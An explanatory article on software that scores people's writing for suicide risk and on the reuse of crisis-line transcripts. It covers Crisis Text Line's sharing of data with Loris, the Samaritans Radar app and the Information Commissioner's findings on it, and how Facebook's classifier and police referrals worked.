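# Suicide-risk detection and crisis-line data sharing: lessons for AI assistants

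## What are suicide-risk detection and crisis-line data reuse?

Suicide-risk detection is the use of software to score a person's words or behaviour for signs of suicidal thoughts, plans or imminent danger. Charities and social networks have run such software, and some makers of AI assistants now do too. AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Meta AI, that were not built as health services. Crisis-line data reuse is a separate practice in which an organisation that supports people in distress keeps a record of what they wrote and later uses it for another purpose, such as research, training or a commercial product. The two practices often draw on the same kind of writing.

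Suicide kills about 700,000 people a year worldwide, and many people write about suicidal thoughts before they tell a doctor or a relative. Using data from OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, NPR estimated in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with the chatbot. Detection could help reach some of these people in time, but it also means that strangers and software read some of the most private things people write, often without their knowledge.

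### Crisis lines and the records they leave

A crisis line is a phone, text or chat service where trained staff or volunteers listen to people in distress, try to understand the problem and suggest further help. In the United States the national service is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of independent local centres that Vibrant Emotional Health administers. Samaritans, a charity, does similar work in the UK and Ireland by phone, email, letter and online chat, and in person. Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit, connects people with volunteers by text message, WhatsApp and web chat.

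A spoken conversation leaves no copy unless someone records it. According to its *Privacy Statement*, Samaritans does not record the audio of calls, but it does store the caller's number, the time of the call and the concerns the caller raised. A typed conversation produces a word-for-word transcript because the system has to store earlier messages for the volunteer to read while replying, and that transcript exists until someone deletes it. Samaritans keeps emails and online chats for 30 days after the last contact. Under its *Privacy Policy*, Crisis Text Line keeps a record of every conversation and may hold identifying information for up to seven years.

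Phone calls to crisis lines also leave records. Callers to 988 hear a greeting that warns them they may be recorded, and according to 988 Lifeline's *What does confidential mean*, some centres use recordings for training. Counsellors also take notes, and centres must keep contact records for at least three years. 988 Lifeline therefore tells callers that "confidential" does not mean "anonymous", because the service keeps the information but restricts who may see it. A text transcript is still much easier to reuse than a counsellor's notes, because software can search, score and copy it with no further work.

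### Recognising, judging and predicting

People often use "detecting suicide risk" for three different tasks, which an invented example helps to separate. Late one evening, Nora, who until recently ran a bakery, types: "I've lost the shop, and it's a month since we buried my brother. I keep thinking everyone would be better off if I were dead. I can't do another week of this."

Recognition means deciding whether a text expresses suicidal thoughts, as Nora's does. Software can attempt this by looking for telling phrases. Facebook (2018) described a tool that also used worried comments from friends and family as a signal. The software still makes mistakes, since people joke, quote songs and exaggerate. A false positive is a person or post that the software wrongly flags as at risk. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly at risk. It can be low even for software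 that seems accurate, because genuine cases are rare.

Judging imminent danger means deciding whether Nora may act within hours or days. "I can't do another week" could mean a deadline or exhaustion, and the words alone aren't enough to tell which. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model could make this judgment from the language of a chat. The study used 3,309 chats from Sahar, an Israeli online crisis service, all of which involved some suicide risk. In 312 of them, a volunteer and a supervisor had judged the danger imminent and brought in the police or a child protection bureau. The model had to identify those 312 chats.

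The model identified imminent-risk chats only moderately well. Just under 47% of the chats it flagged were imminent-risk, and it missed about half of those it should have found. Talk of a specific plan and the intention to carry it out was the strongest sign of imminent risk, with an odds ratio of 1.77 (a figure above 1 means that such language made the imminent label more likely). Phrases about depression and emotional pain made the label slightly less likely, with ratios of 0.81 and 0.87. Agreement between trained people was also imperfect. When three psychologists sorted 600 Sahar chats without seeing the volunteers' labels, their agreement with the volunteers was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

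The model was built to predict whether Sahar's staff would decide to call for help. Nobody can tell from the transcript whether the person would otherwise have attempted suicide.

Prediction means estimating whether someone will attempt suicide or die by suicide at some later time. Researchers can test a prediction only if they learn what happened afterwards, so this work usually relies on medical records. Levi-Belz and colleagues cite a model that used patients' messages to their clinicians to predict suicide-related events over the next 30 days about as accurately as widely used assessment questionnaires. According to *Identifying and Predicting Intentional Self-Harm in Electronic Health Record Clinical Notes*, fewer than a third of patients who harm themselves and attempt suicide disclose their thoughts of doing so beforehand. Software that recognised every suicidal sentence would still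 miss people who never write one, and it would flag many who never make an attempt. The number of posts a company's software has flagged is therefore a measure of recognition and doesn't show that lives were saved.

### One message, from writing to reuse

What happens to Nora's message depends on where she types it, but the stages are much the same everywhere.

Terms-of-service consent is agreement that an organisation infers from someone's use of a service whose terms permit the data use, whether or not the person read them. If Nora texts 988, she answers a short survey and accepts the terms of service before a counsellor joins, as 988 Lifeline explains. At Crisis Text Line, starting a conversation counts as agreement to the privacy policy. On a social network, she accepted the terms when she opened her account, perhaps years ago. Advance consent is permission that a person gives while well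 for someone to alert others, or to act, in a later crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature based on advance consent. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept the invitation and receives no alerts without accepting.

Software then scores the message. At Crisis Text Line, an automated process may move Nora up the queue for a volunteer, which is close to what she came for. On a social network, the score can determine whether an employee looks at the message at all. Either way, the score is new information about Nora's mental health that she did not write and may never see. Her agreement to publish a post is weak evidence that she agreed to be assessed.

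The next step is human review, in which a person checks what the software has flagged before anyone is contacted. In *Under the hood*, Facebook engineers described a staff member reading each detected post and deciding whether its author might need support, and they conceded that the classifier was "not 100 percent effective". OpenAI has a small team of trained reviewers and aims to finish each review in under an hour. The reviewer can read Nora's text and perhaps some context, but cannot see her. Mason Marks warns in *Artificial Intelligence for Suicide Prediction* that a high score may nudge reviewers towards calling the police even when they have doubts. Accountability becomes an issue at this step because an employee has made a decision about Nora that she may have no way to question.

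Responses range in force from a helpline number on Nora's screen to a referral, which is a company's report about a user to the police or emergency services. A referral may lead to a wellness check, a visit by police or other first responders to see whether someone is safe. Fortune (2017) reported that Facebook's staff sometimes called local authorities and that, by the company's count, first responders had checked on more than 100 people in one month after its software raised a concern. Crisis lines also contact emergency services, though they describe this as rare. *988 & Your Privacy*, a local government page from Oconto County, Wisconsin, reports that "a small percentage" of 988 calls need the emergency number 911.

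Crisis Text Line tells users that saying "I'm feeling suicidal" will not necessarily bring emergency services. As an example of when it might involve them, it describes someone who has the intent, desire and ability to die, plans to act soon, and cannot or will not calm the situation with the volunteer's help. Nora's message alone does not fit that description, so a volunteer would need to ask her more. A social network's reviewer has a harder task because they may have only the post to go on.

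If officers visit Nora and the visit goes badly, the people who built the software, the reviewer who made the call and the officers themselves all contributed, and an outsider would struggle to work out which of them went wrong. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance*, an overview of the field, found little public information about Facebook's wellness checks, including whether the company gave responders a user's location. An accountability gap exists when a system can harm people and no outside body has both the knowledge and the power to correct it.

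Crisis-line messages can remain stored after the crisis ends. Nora can ask Crisis Text Line to delete her transcript by sending the word "DELETE", but she has to know that she can. Under UK and EU law, the data controller, the body that decides why and how personal data is used, is responsible for the stored record. According to *A guide to controllers and processors*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, controllers have the heaviest duties. Identifying the controller can take some effort. For example, some Samaritans branches are independent charities and separate controllers from the central organisation.

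Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one the person gave it for. Nora wrote to get help. Her transcript may later help train counsellors or software, or become part of a research collection. There is a strong case for some of this reuse. Levi-Belz and colleagues could not have studied imminent risk without four years of real chats. Commercial reuse is harder to connect with what Nora wanted. Until 2022, Crisis Text Line shared conversation data with a company called Loris. The Waltonian's *The Crisis Text Line Responds to Scrutiny Over Sharing Data with For-Profit* reported that Loris wanted to make customer support "more human, empathetic and scalable".

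The usual defence of such sharing is de-identification, the removal of names and other identifying details from data. This makes a person harder to recognise, but not impossible. Even without Nora's name and phone number, a neighbour who reads about the lost shop and the brother's funeral may still know who wrote the message. ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* treats people as identifiable in some circumstances even when nobody knows their names. SCL's *ICO publishes anonymisation guidance* notes that new technology and additional data can make people easier to identify, so the risk can grow after the data is released. By then it may be too late for Nora to object, because Crisis Text Line may share non-identifiable data with third parties "for any reason", keeps it indefinitely, and cannot take back what it has already shared.

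### Why a hospital's duties rarely apply

If Nora had said the same things to a hospital psychiatrist in the United States, stricter rules would have covered them. The health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health plans, clearinghouses and care providers that handle billing and similar transactions electronically. HHS, the federal health department, has no authority under HIPAA's privacy rule over other kinds of private business, so most platforms and many charities fall outside it. Research ethics rules apply mainly to research that federal agencies fund or conduct, so a platform that tests detection software on its own users generally needs no ethics board's approval, as Marks points out. Organisations can also set their own rules, as Samaritans does by requiring informed consent from anyone its researchers contact.

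### The cases in order

- October 2014: Samaritans launches Radar, a Twitter plug-in that emails users about worrying tweets from accounts they monitor, and suspends it nine days later.
- November 2017: Facebook announces software that looks for suicidal posts and live videos, in Rosen (2017), *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*.
- January 2022: Crisis Text Line, in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022), ends its data sharing with Loris and asks the company to delete what it holds.
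- Autumn 2025: OpenAI releases the data from which NPR later estimates how many ChatGPT users discuss suicide or self-harm.
- May 2026: OpenAI begins to offer Trusted Contact to adult ChatGPT users.

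## Why was the Samaritans' Twitter monitoring app withdrawn within days?

Samaritans Radar was a free Twitter plug-in that alerted people when someone they followed seemed to be struggling. The charity launched it on 29 October 2014 and suspended it on 7 November, after Twitter users with mental health conditions protested that it made them less safe. The Information Commissioner's Office concluded that Radar was unlikely to have complied with data protection law, but not until 19 December, six weeks after the suspension. Samaritans closed the app permanently on 10 March 2015.

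Samaritans built Radar to give people a second chance to see a friend's tweet they had missed. According to Responsible Data's retrospective, *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter*, the charity knew of people who had shared suicidal thoughts on Twitter, received no reply and gone on to take their own lives. In its launch announcement, Samaritans also cited a 2013 study that found an association between rates of tweets from people at risk and actual suicide rates. That association suggests that Twitter reflects distress across a population, but it doesn't show that a particular person who tweets a particular phrase is in danger, which is what Radar had to judge.

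### How Radar worked

The digital agency Jam built the app, called Radar. Subscribers connected their Twitter accounts on its website, and the software searched the tweets of everyone they followed for set words and phrases. The BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* lists "hate myself", "help me" and "need someone to talk to" among them. Researchers at Cardiff University supplied some of the phrases after analysing websites where people express suicidal thoughts. They wrote on PsyPost that early testing with 300 young people had helped remove some false positives. They called the app "a positive step forward but not a panacea" and expected it to have trouble with flippant remarks, such as a pupil's complaint about a boring maths lesson.

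When the software found a match, it emailed the subscriber a link to a tweet from someone who "may be going through a tough time". In *Trying out Samaritans Radar*, celesteh described signing up to test it. One email arrived about 20 minutes after the tweet and another after seven. Each linked to a page that showed the tweet and asked whether the subscriber was worried about it. Clicking "yes" brought up advice to check whether the tweet was out of character, gently ask how the person was doing, and pass on the Samaritans' phone number.

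Nobody at Samaritans read a tweet before the app sent an email about it, and nobody told the person who had written the tweet. Twitter and Samaritans already had a more cautious arrangement, which the launch announcement also described. If a user reported that someone seemed suicidal, Twitter's safety staff checked the report and then contacted both people with advice and the charity's details.

By 2 November, about 3,000 people had activated Radar and it was reportedly tracking more than 1.64 million accounts, according to Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014). That is roughly 550 accounts for every subscriber, and nobody had asked the account holders for permission. Campaigners' lower figure of over 900,000 accounts was for 30 October, the day after the launch, so the two counts are compatible.

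Samaritans also planned to store the Twitter IDs of subscribers and of everyone they followed, any flagged tweets for 30 days, and a count of how often the software had flagged each person. Jon Baines, a data protection specialist, quoted these plans from the charity's briefing for journalists in *Samaritans Radar – serious privacy concerns raised* (2014), a post on his blog Information Rights and Wrongs. Within two days of the launch, the charity had cut the 30 days to seven and dropped the mention of the count. Joe Ferns, its executive director of policy, said the count was left over from an earlier stage of development.

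### What Twitter users objected to

Much of the opposition came from the people Radar was supposed to help. Their most immediate fear was that followers who wished them harm would sign up. Anyone can follow an open account, and the software could not distinguish a friend from someone with a grudge. A former Samaritans volunteer whom Baines quoted asked, "What if your stalker was a follower?"

The blogger Bear Faced Lady, who had phoned Samaritans during periods of depression and valued it, wrote in *An app for everything and everything for an app* (2014) that someone had already used her tweets to stalk her in 2011. The police told her then to make her account private. Ferns gave the same advice to people who did not want Radar to scan them, and she asked why she should have to withdraw from Twitter to avoid an app she had never signed up to.

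celesteh thought the risk from bullies was real but pointed out that Radar only automated something they could already do by hand. That is true, though a bully working by hand has to keep watching, whereas Radar would have sent word of a bad night by email. Nobody seems to have documented a case of this in the nine days the app ran. The ICO later noted that it had received no complaints indicating that anyone had suffered damage and distress, so the objection rests on a foreseeable risk and not on recorded harm.

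Users also feared losing a place where they could talk. Adrian Short's petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014), which gathered 1,253 supporters, described fragile support networks on Twitter among people with mental health problems, who every day used phrases like those Radar flagged, often without wanting anyone to intervene. The petitioners warned that some would censor themselves or leave, and that others were becoming reluctant to phone the helpline. How We Get To Next's *Together in Public* reported that some users with mental health issues did lock their accounts or leave Twitter, but didn't give a number. Ferns had also worried about losing these conversations, but he argued in the launch announcement that failing to make the online environment safer risked "shutting these discussions down and driving them underground".

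*Twitter, Apps, and Depression* (2014), a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, speculated that once people knew about Radar, someone with depression might assume that any friend who asked how they were had been prompted by software. A kind message could then seem like proof that nobody really cared. A reader replied that people often use such worries as an excuse not to step in, and that this does suicidal people more harm.

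The charity's first answers did little to calm the critics. In a statement on 30 October, which another critic copied into the blog post *Samaritans* (2014), it said it had aimed Radar particularly at people who use Twitter to keep in touch with friends, but the software scanned everyone a subscriber followed. Samaritans also let individuals join an opt-out list that it had first created for organisations whose tweets often contained the trigger phrases. To use the list, a person had to know that Radar existed and then identify themselves to the charity. Paul Bernal, a law lecturer at the University of East Anglia, argued in *Samaritans Radar* (2014) that people with bad experiences of mental health services would worry that joining the list marked them out. He and the petitioners wanted an opt-in system, although Bernal thought even advance consent was imperfect because people change their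 minds.

### Are public posts free to analyse?

The charity's main defence was that Radar used only public tweets. In its briefing for journalists, the charity concluded from this that "user privacy is not an issue".

That position has considerable merit. Subscribers saw only tweets that were already in their timelines. celesteh noted that companies were scanning Twitter for mentions of brands on a much larger scale and drew far less anger for it. Practical Ethics found the privacy objection unconvincing because a worried friend could read someone's tweets for warning signs without telling them, and it was unclear why using an app should make a moral difference.

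Bernal argued that tweets are public to different degrees. He cited an analysis from late 2013 in which 60% of active accounts had fewer than 100 followers and 97% had fewer than 1,000. A tweet that began with another user's name appeared only in the timelines of people who followed both accounts. Someone who writes such a reply late at night can reasonably expect only a few readers, just as two people talking quietly in a pub don't expect the whole room to listen.

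Baines argued that Radar did more than pass tweets on. Suppose Nora, the former baker in the earlier example, had tweeted her message to 80 followers. Anyone online could have read it and drawn their own conclusions. A Radar subscriber would have received the tweet along with a suicide-prevention charity's suggestion that Nora might be in trouble, a suggestion she had not published herself.

This also partly answers Practical Ethics. A friend who checks on Nora has chosen to pay attention to her and knows something about her life. Radar applied the same phrase list to everyone its subscribers followed and sent the results to whoever had signed up, whatever their motives. On commercial scanning, the petitioners replied that they knew of no other Twitter app that judged people's mental health and shared that judgement to encourage others to intervene. Commercial scanning may well deserve more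 scrutiny than it gets, but that doesn't make Radar harmless.

### What the Information Commissioner decided

On 4 November the charity argued that it was neither the data controller nor a processor acting for one, that the tweets were available under Twitter's terms, and that exemptions would probably apply anyway because "vital interests" were at stake. Baines reproduced and disputed this legal position in *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar*. The charity suspended the app on 7 November.

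The ICO continued its inquiry after the suspension, met the charity and sent its conclusions by letter. Baines obtained the letter through a freedom-of-information request, which the ICO at first refused, and published it in full on Information Rights and Wrongs.

The ICO first considered whether Radar had used personal data, which Samaritans denied. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, personal data meant data relating to an identifiable living person. Samaritans had stored Twitter IDs that anyone could easily link to individuals. Radar had also singled people out to treat them differently, which the ICO regarded as processing personal data even where no name was attached.

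The ICO then held that Samaritans was a data controller because it had set up and promoted Radar, even though an agency had developed and hosted the app. Baines had reached the same conclusion from a ruling that the EU's Court of Justice had made against Google that May. Google had argued that it could not be the controller of personal data on the pages it indexed because it neither knew of the data nor controlled it, but the court disagreed because Google decided why and how the indexing happened. Baines added that if Samaritans was not Radar's controller, the app's subscribers would have to be, and that a charity with no role in the processing could hardly run an opt-out list.

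The Act set stricter conditions for "sensitive personal data", which included health information. Samaritans told the ICO that it had not aimed the service at people with mental health problems. But the ICO pointed to the charity's publicity, which referred to "suicidal tweets" and helping vulnerable people, and found it highly likely that some flagged tweets revealed something about their authors' health.

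Samaritans fell back on a clause that permitted the use of sensitive data that a person had deliberately made public. The ICO did not rule on whether the clause applied, but replied that an organisation must handle personal information fairly even when it is publicly visible. An email from Samaritans carries weight and would change how a reader saw a tweet it flagged, particularly if the author had not been distressed at all.

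Fairness under the Act depended partly on what people could reasonably expect. The ICO thought Twitter users were unlikely to expect certain phrases to trigger an automatic email about their state of mind, and the charity had neither informed them nor sought their consent. Samaritans had said publicly that its checks included an impact assessment, but it told the ICO that it had completed only parts of one, apparently because it believed public tweets did not require a full review of the privacy risks. Most of the app's testers had some connection with the project, and many were keen for it to succeed.

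The ICO also questioned whether Radar's alerts were accurate enough for the processing to be fair, though it set no minimum success rate. It cited media reports that only 4% of the alerts were genuine, which would mean 24 false positives for every real case, but it had not measured the rate itself. Digiday, an advertising trade publication, credited the figure to The Register. The figure may come from a report, mentioned in a reader's comment on Baines's blog, of 10 genuine cases among 258 accounts flagged on the first day. It is unclear who decided which cases were genuine.

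A low positive predictive value can be acceptable. If a false alarm only leads a friend to ask how someone is, 24 unnecessary questions may be worth asking to reach one person in danger. But Radar's false alarms also suggested that people were in mental distress when they had shown no sign of it, and The Register's *Yes, Samaritans, the law does apply to you* (2014) warned that subscribers who received too many alerts would start to ignore them.

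The ICO's letter did not address the "vital interests" argument. Baines had already pointed out that this exemption applied only when processing was necessary to protect someone and the organisation could not reasonably obtain consent. The ICO's guidance gave the example of a hospital treating someone after a serious road accident. Radar's emails arrived minutes late and went to people who might do nothing, and celesteh's email service had filed them in a folder that did not trigger phone alerts. The charity could also have asked people for permission in advance.

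The ICO concluded that Radar "did risk causing distress to individuals" and was unlikely to have complied with the Act. Its letter contained no fine or order. The ICO credited the charity with good intentions and a quick response, and strongly recommended that it publish a privacy impact assessment before any similar project. The conclusion became public only because Baines had asked for the documents.

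### How the charity closed the case

After suspending the app, Samaritans still denied being the data controller. In a reply to someone who had asked for their data, it agreed to take on a controller's obligations "voluntarily" and waived the usual £10 fee. Baines published the reply in *The voluntary data controller* (2014). When announcing the suspension, Ferns had promised tests of "potential changes and adaptations" to Radar, but by March 2015 the charity had decided against reviving it. Its chief executive, Catherine Johnstone, told Civil Society that Radar was "not the right online tool" and that the charity had deleted the data (*Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently*, 2015). The charity then spent six months consulting users and privacy experts about online support, and published the findings that November.

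Samaritans says on its website that it suspended Radar after concerns about privacy, self-censorship and bullying, and acknowledges that it never notified the people it monitored or asked for their consent. It does not mention the ICO's conclusion there.

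## How did Facebook detect suicide risk, and what followed a flag?

Facebook's software scored posts and live videos for signs of suicidal thoughts and sent the highest-scoring ones to the company's own staff. They could dismiss the flag, show the author where to find support or, if they thought the danger was immediate, call the emergency services. Unlike Samaritans Radar, the software did not alert anyone's followers, which avoided what Twitter users had feared most, an alert that reached a stalker or a bully. But it also let a private company send police to someone's door because of a post, and Facebook has never published how often those visits found a person in danger.

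### From friends' reports to scanning

By 2017 Facebook had offered suicide-prevention tools for more than ten years, and they depended on other users. A friend reported a worrying post, and an employee read the report. Facebook might then show the post's author a helpline number or suggest wording for a message to a friend. When its engineers described the software that came next, Facebook (2018) acknowledged that users never reported many suicidal posts and reported others too late.

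Live video made delay more dangerous. The Ringer (2017) noted that Facebook's turn to artificial intelligence followed "a string of suicides livestreamed on the service". In March 2017, Facebook's *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools* (Callison-Burch, Guadagno and Davis) announced that viewers could now report a live broadcast or contact the person directly, while the broadcaster would see sources of help on screen. Facebook may leave such a broadcast running. *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders*, the current policy of Facebook's parent company, Meta, explains that experts advise leaving it up for as long as possible to give a friend or relative more time to call for help.

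The same announcement introduced two uses of pattern recognition. One made the option to report "suicide or self injury" more prominent on posts that resembled those reported earlier. The other, a limited test in the United States, sent posts to reviewers even if nobody had reported them. In November 2017 Rosen extended this proactive scanning to other countries, but not to the EU.

The software also moved the most worrying reports to the front of the reviewers' queue. By Facebook's count, these reached local authorities twice as quickly as other reports. Staff would probably have hurried the most alarming cases anyway, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the software.

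### How the classifier worked

Facebook's engineers started with a list of keywords and phrases, as Radar did, but it flagged too many flippant remarks. Facebook gave the example of a user saying they had so much homework that they wanted to kill themselves.

Facebook turned instead to a classifier, software that learns to sort items from examples that people have labelled. Its reviewers had been judging posts that friends reported, and the posts the reviewers considered suicidal became the positive examples. At first the negative examples were, in effect, everything else on Facebook, and the classifier raised too many false positives to be useful.

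Facebook said its breakthrough came from using a smaller set of negative examples, made up of posts that friends had reported but reviewers had judged harmless. A homework complaint that worried someone enough to report it is much more useful for training a classifier than a holiday photo, which is easy to tell apart from a suicidal post.

Like the Sahar model, the classifier learned to reproduce people's decisions, in this case those of Facebook's reviewers. People whose friends never reported them were missing from its training examples.

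The first text model split each post into chunks of varying length and compared how often each chunk appeared in the two sets of examples. It gave a chunk a positive weight if it was more common in suicidal posts and a negative weight if it was more common in harmless ones. Suppose "kill myself" had a weight of +2 and "so much homework" a weight of −3. The homework complaint, which contains both phrases, would score −1 and not be flagged, whereas a keyword rule would have flagged it. These weights are made up, as were those in Facebook's own illustration.

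One model scored the post and a second scored the comments beneath it. Comments helped because friends often know whether someone is joking, and replies such as "Are you OK?" suggested that friends were taking the post seriously. Facebook said it used the comments in aggregated, de-identified form. The software also used the type of post, the time of day and the day of the week. Experts had told the company that suicidal thoughts were common in the early hours and on Sundays, before the working week starts.

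A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, then combined all these numbers into one score. Each tree applied a series of yes-or-no tests to the post and produced a number, and the score was the average of the trees' results. Posts that scored high enough went to a reviewer.

Facebook later added neural networks that represented words by their meaning, so the software could treat differently worded phrases as similar. Two of these rescored the posts and the comments. A third learned from individual comments on posts that reviewers had escalated for a possible in-person visit. People in imminent danger tended to receive comments such as "Tell me where you are", while less urgent posts drew replies such as "Call anytime". The random forest received the highest, the average and other summary values of these comment scores.

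Suppose Nora had posted her message about the shop and her brother on Facebook, and that the post itself scored 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version of the evening, three friends reply "Call anytime", "I'm here for you" and "So sorry about the shop", and their comments score 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. In the other, the replies are "Tell me where you are", "Has anyone heard from her?" and "So sorry about the shop", which score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. An invented forest of three very simple trees would treat the two versions like this:

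| Question each tree asks | Calm replies | Alarmed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Does the post score above 0.5? (yes 0.6, no 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Does any comment score above 0.7? (yes 0.9, no 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Do the comments average above 0.5? (yes 0.8, no 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average of the three trees | 0.30 | 0.77 |

If the threshold for human review were 0.5, only the second post would reach an employee, although Nora wrote the same words in both. Those words would also have scored 0.30 if nobody had replied. A more explicit post might pass the threshold without comments, but a system that relies on comments from worried friends is likely to work less well for people who have no friends reading their posts.

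In Facebook's best-performing classifier, text features accounted for 80% of the total feature importance, and circumstantial features, such as the number of reactions, accounted for the rest. For languages with few examples, the company used models that applied patterns learned from languages with more. It did not publish error rates for any language, so outsiders can't tell whether the software worked as well for Finnish speakers as for English speakers.

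This is the system as Facebook described it in 2018. In September 2021 the company added a notice to its older posts saying that the information might be outdated and that the algorithms were "not intended to diagnose or treat any mental health or other condition".

### From a flag to a wellness check

Posts flagged by the software and posts reported by friends went through the same human review. Facebook had thousands of reviewers, including a dedicated group trained in suicide and self-harm. For videos, the review tools showed the points where comments, reactions and reports had increased, so reviewers did not have to watch from the beginning.

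If the reviewer thought the person was at risk, Facebook showed them support options, such as a helpline number or a prompt to contact a friend. These appeared the next time the person opened Facebook, which could have been minutes or days later.

If the danger seemed imminent, Facebook could refer the case to emergency services. Software helped staff find the right service, and Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, told NPR that it also combined various pieces of information to locate the person. In the United States, the call usually went to a local 911 centre, according to *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*, an NPR story carried by MPR News.

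Meta, Facebook's parent company, discloses only part of this process. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), a study of referral policies, examined terms under which Meta may contact law enforcement "based on our assessment". The terms do not identify who makes that assessment, and the study found no commitment to notify users after a referral. According to Meta's separate *Suicide prevention* page, a member of the reviewing team decides whether to "recommend" contacting emergency responders, but Meta doesn't say who acts on the recommendation.

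The scores are health-related records, though Facebook did not classify them as sensitive health information. A representative told Business Insider that after 30 days the company deleted scores too low to need review. Facebook did not answer when asked how long it kept higher scores or records of how its staff responded to them.

### The referral counts and what they leave out

The figures that Facebook and Meta have released all come from the company, and they don't all count the same thing.

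| Announced | Company's figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Over 100 wellness checks | One month, after the software raised a concern |
| September 2018 | Over 1,000 wellness checks | Since proactive detection began in 2017 |
| November 2018 | About 3,500 reports to emergency responders | One year, after the software raised a concern, outside Europe |
| July 2026 | Over 19,000 referrals | Calendar year 2025, worldwide |

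The 2018 figures are hard to reconcile because the total more than tripled in about two months. "Over 1,000" may have been a cautious minimum, or the company may have counted responders' checks in September but its own reports to responders in November.

The increase between 2018 and 2025 is also difficult to interpret. The 2018 figure of 3,500 came to about ten a day and left out cases that began with a report from another user. The 2025 figure, from Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, works out to about 52 a day. It covers referrals made when the company became aware of a post suggesting a credible risk, and Meta does not separate the posts its software found from those that users reported. More referrals could reflect better detection, wider coverage, more people in distress or a lower threshold for calling the police.

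None of the counts includes a positive predictive value. The World Economic Forum's *Facebook is using machine learning to prevent suicide* (2017) quotes Facebook's claim that its software was "actually more accurate" than people's reports, but the company published no test that would let anyone check. In 2018, NPR asked how many of the 3,500 cases had been real emergencies, and Facebook would not say.

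Facebook did publish other percentages that are easy to mistake for accuracy rates. Fortune (2019) reported that Facebook removed or put a warning screen over more than 1.5 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content between April and June of that year, and had found 95% of them itself. The 95% is a share of the content Facebook acted on, so it doesn't measure how many suicidal posts the software missed or how many harmless ones it sent to reviewers.

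Techdirt's *The Internet Giant's Dilemma* (2019) quoted a New York Times report in which Facebook said that, for privacy reasons, it did not track what happened after its calls to the police. Some mental health experts told the newspaper that such calls could provoke a suicide, force people who were not suicidal into psychiatric evaluations, or lead to arrests or shootings.

The same New York Times investigation obtained police reports of four cases that Facebook had referred, which New Atlas summarised in *Facebook's suicide prevention algorithm raises ethical concerns*. In one, Facebook helped officers locate a person who was livestreaming a suicide attempt, and they arrived in time. In two others, help came too late. In the fourth, police went to a woman's home and she told them she was not suicidal, but they did not believe her and insisted that she go to a hospital for a mental health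 evaluation. Four cases can't show how often each outcome occurs, or whether referrals do more good than harm.

### The dispute over openness

Facebook employees defended the company's choices in a journal article, *Ethics and artificial intelligence* (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018). They traced the system from friends' reports, through sorting the queue, to proactive detection, and argued that the company had reached "ethical balances" between competing values. Dan Muriello and co-author Jennifer Guadagno had worked on the system, Muriello as an engineer on the team that built the tools and Guadagno as one of the three employees who announced the changes of March 2017.

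Facebook's engineers wrote that they wanted high recall, meaning that the software should catch as many of the truly suicidal posts as possible, and that they ran several classifiers together to achieve it. But catching more of these posts usually means flagging more harmless ones too, and reviewers who had to read too many of those would take longer to reach someone in danger. Facebook therefore had to choose a threshold for flagging posts, and it has not published that threshold or the resulting error rates. Having an employee review flagged posts before involving the police made false positives less harmful, but it also meant that a stranger read the posts.

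John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, welcomed Facebook's tools in 2017 but told Psychiatric News there were still no data on how reliable or valid such assessments were. Two years later, in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, he and Ian Barnett, a biostatistician at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that the programme amounted to medical research. According to CBS News, they believed it should meet the standards of clinical research, including outside expert review and informed consent. They also thought public health departments were better suited to work on this scale than a company with a duty to its shareholders. Halsband (2022) saw more promise in cooperation between public and private institutions.

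Mason Marks, who had pressed Facebook for its accuracy rate, worried that people who feared a visit from the police would stop talking openly about suicide. He also noted that a wellness check could expose someone to prosecution in a country such as Singapore, where a suicide attempt was then punishable by up to a year in prison. James Toomey, a contributor to a Harvard health law blog, called the case for regulating the tool like medicine "misguided and alarmist". In *On Social Suicide Prevention*, he urged critics not to reject the tool for being imperfect.

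Davis responded to calls for openness by saying that releasing too many details could let people "play games with the system". The concern has some merit, because someone who wanted to avoid a police visit could learn which phrases to leave out, and someone with a grudge could learn which comments to add to another person's post to get it flagged. But Facebook had already published several of those comments in its engineers' account, along with the role of the time and day. Publishing the classifier's positive predictive value, the share of its flags that were correct, would have revealed much less and would not have helped anyone evade it.

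The privacy argument against tracking outcomes is stronger, because Facebook would have had to collect more information about people's mental health from the police or hospitals. If Facebook had cooperated, an independent researcher could have gathered the results from emergency services and published only totals.

In September 2019 Facebook offered researchers public data on how people talk about suicide on its platforms. Such data can improve knowledge of warning signs, but they don't show whom the software flagged or what the responders found.

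### Why the full system stayed out of the EU

Facebook left the EU out of its 2017 expansion, before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. The law gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes health information. The regulator's own account describes unresolved questions and no ruling against the system, although New Atlas reported that the GDPR "deem[ed]" it a privacy violation.

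That regulator was Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees Facebook in the EU. According to its *Annual Report 2020* (2021), Facebook approached the commission in early 2019 with a plan to scan posts and interactions on Facebook and Instagram and pass the details of users at risk to police and voluntary organisations. The commission questioned whether Facebook had a lawful basis for this and adequate safeguards for special category data. Facebook relied on an exemption for processing in the public interest. The commission suggested that it first consult public health authorities in Europe, and the company agreed, but the pandemic slowed those discussions.

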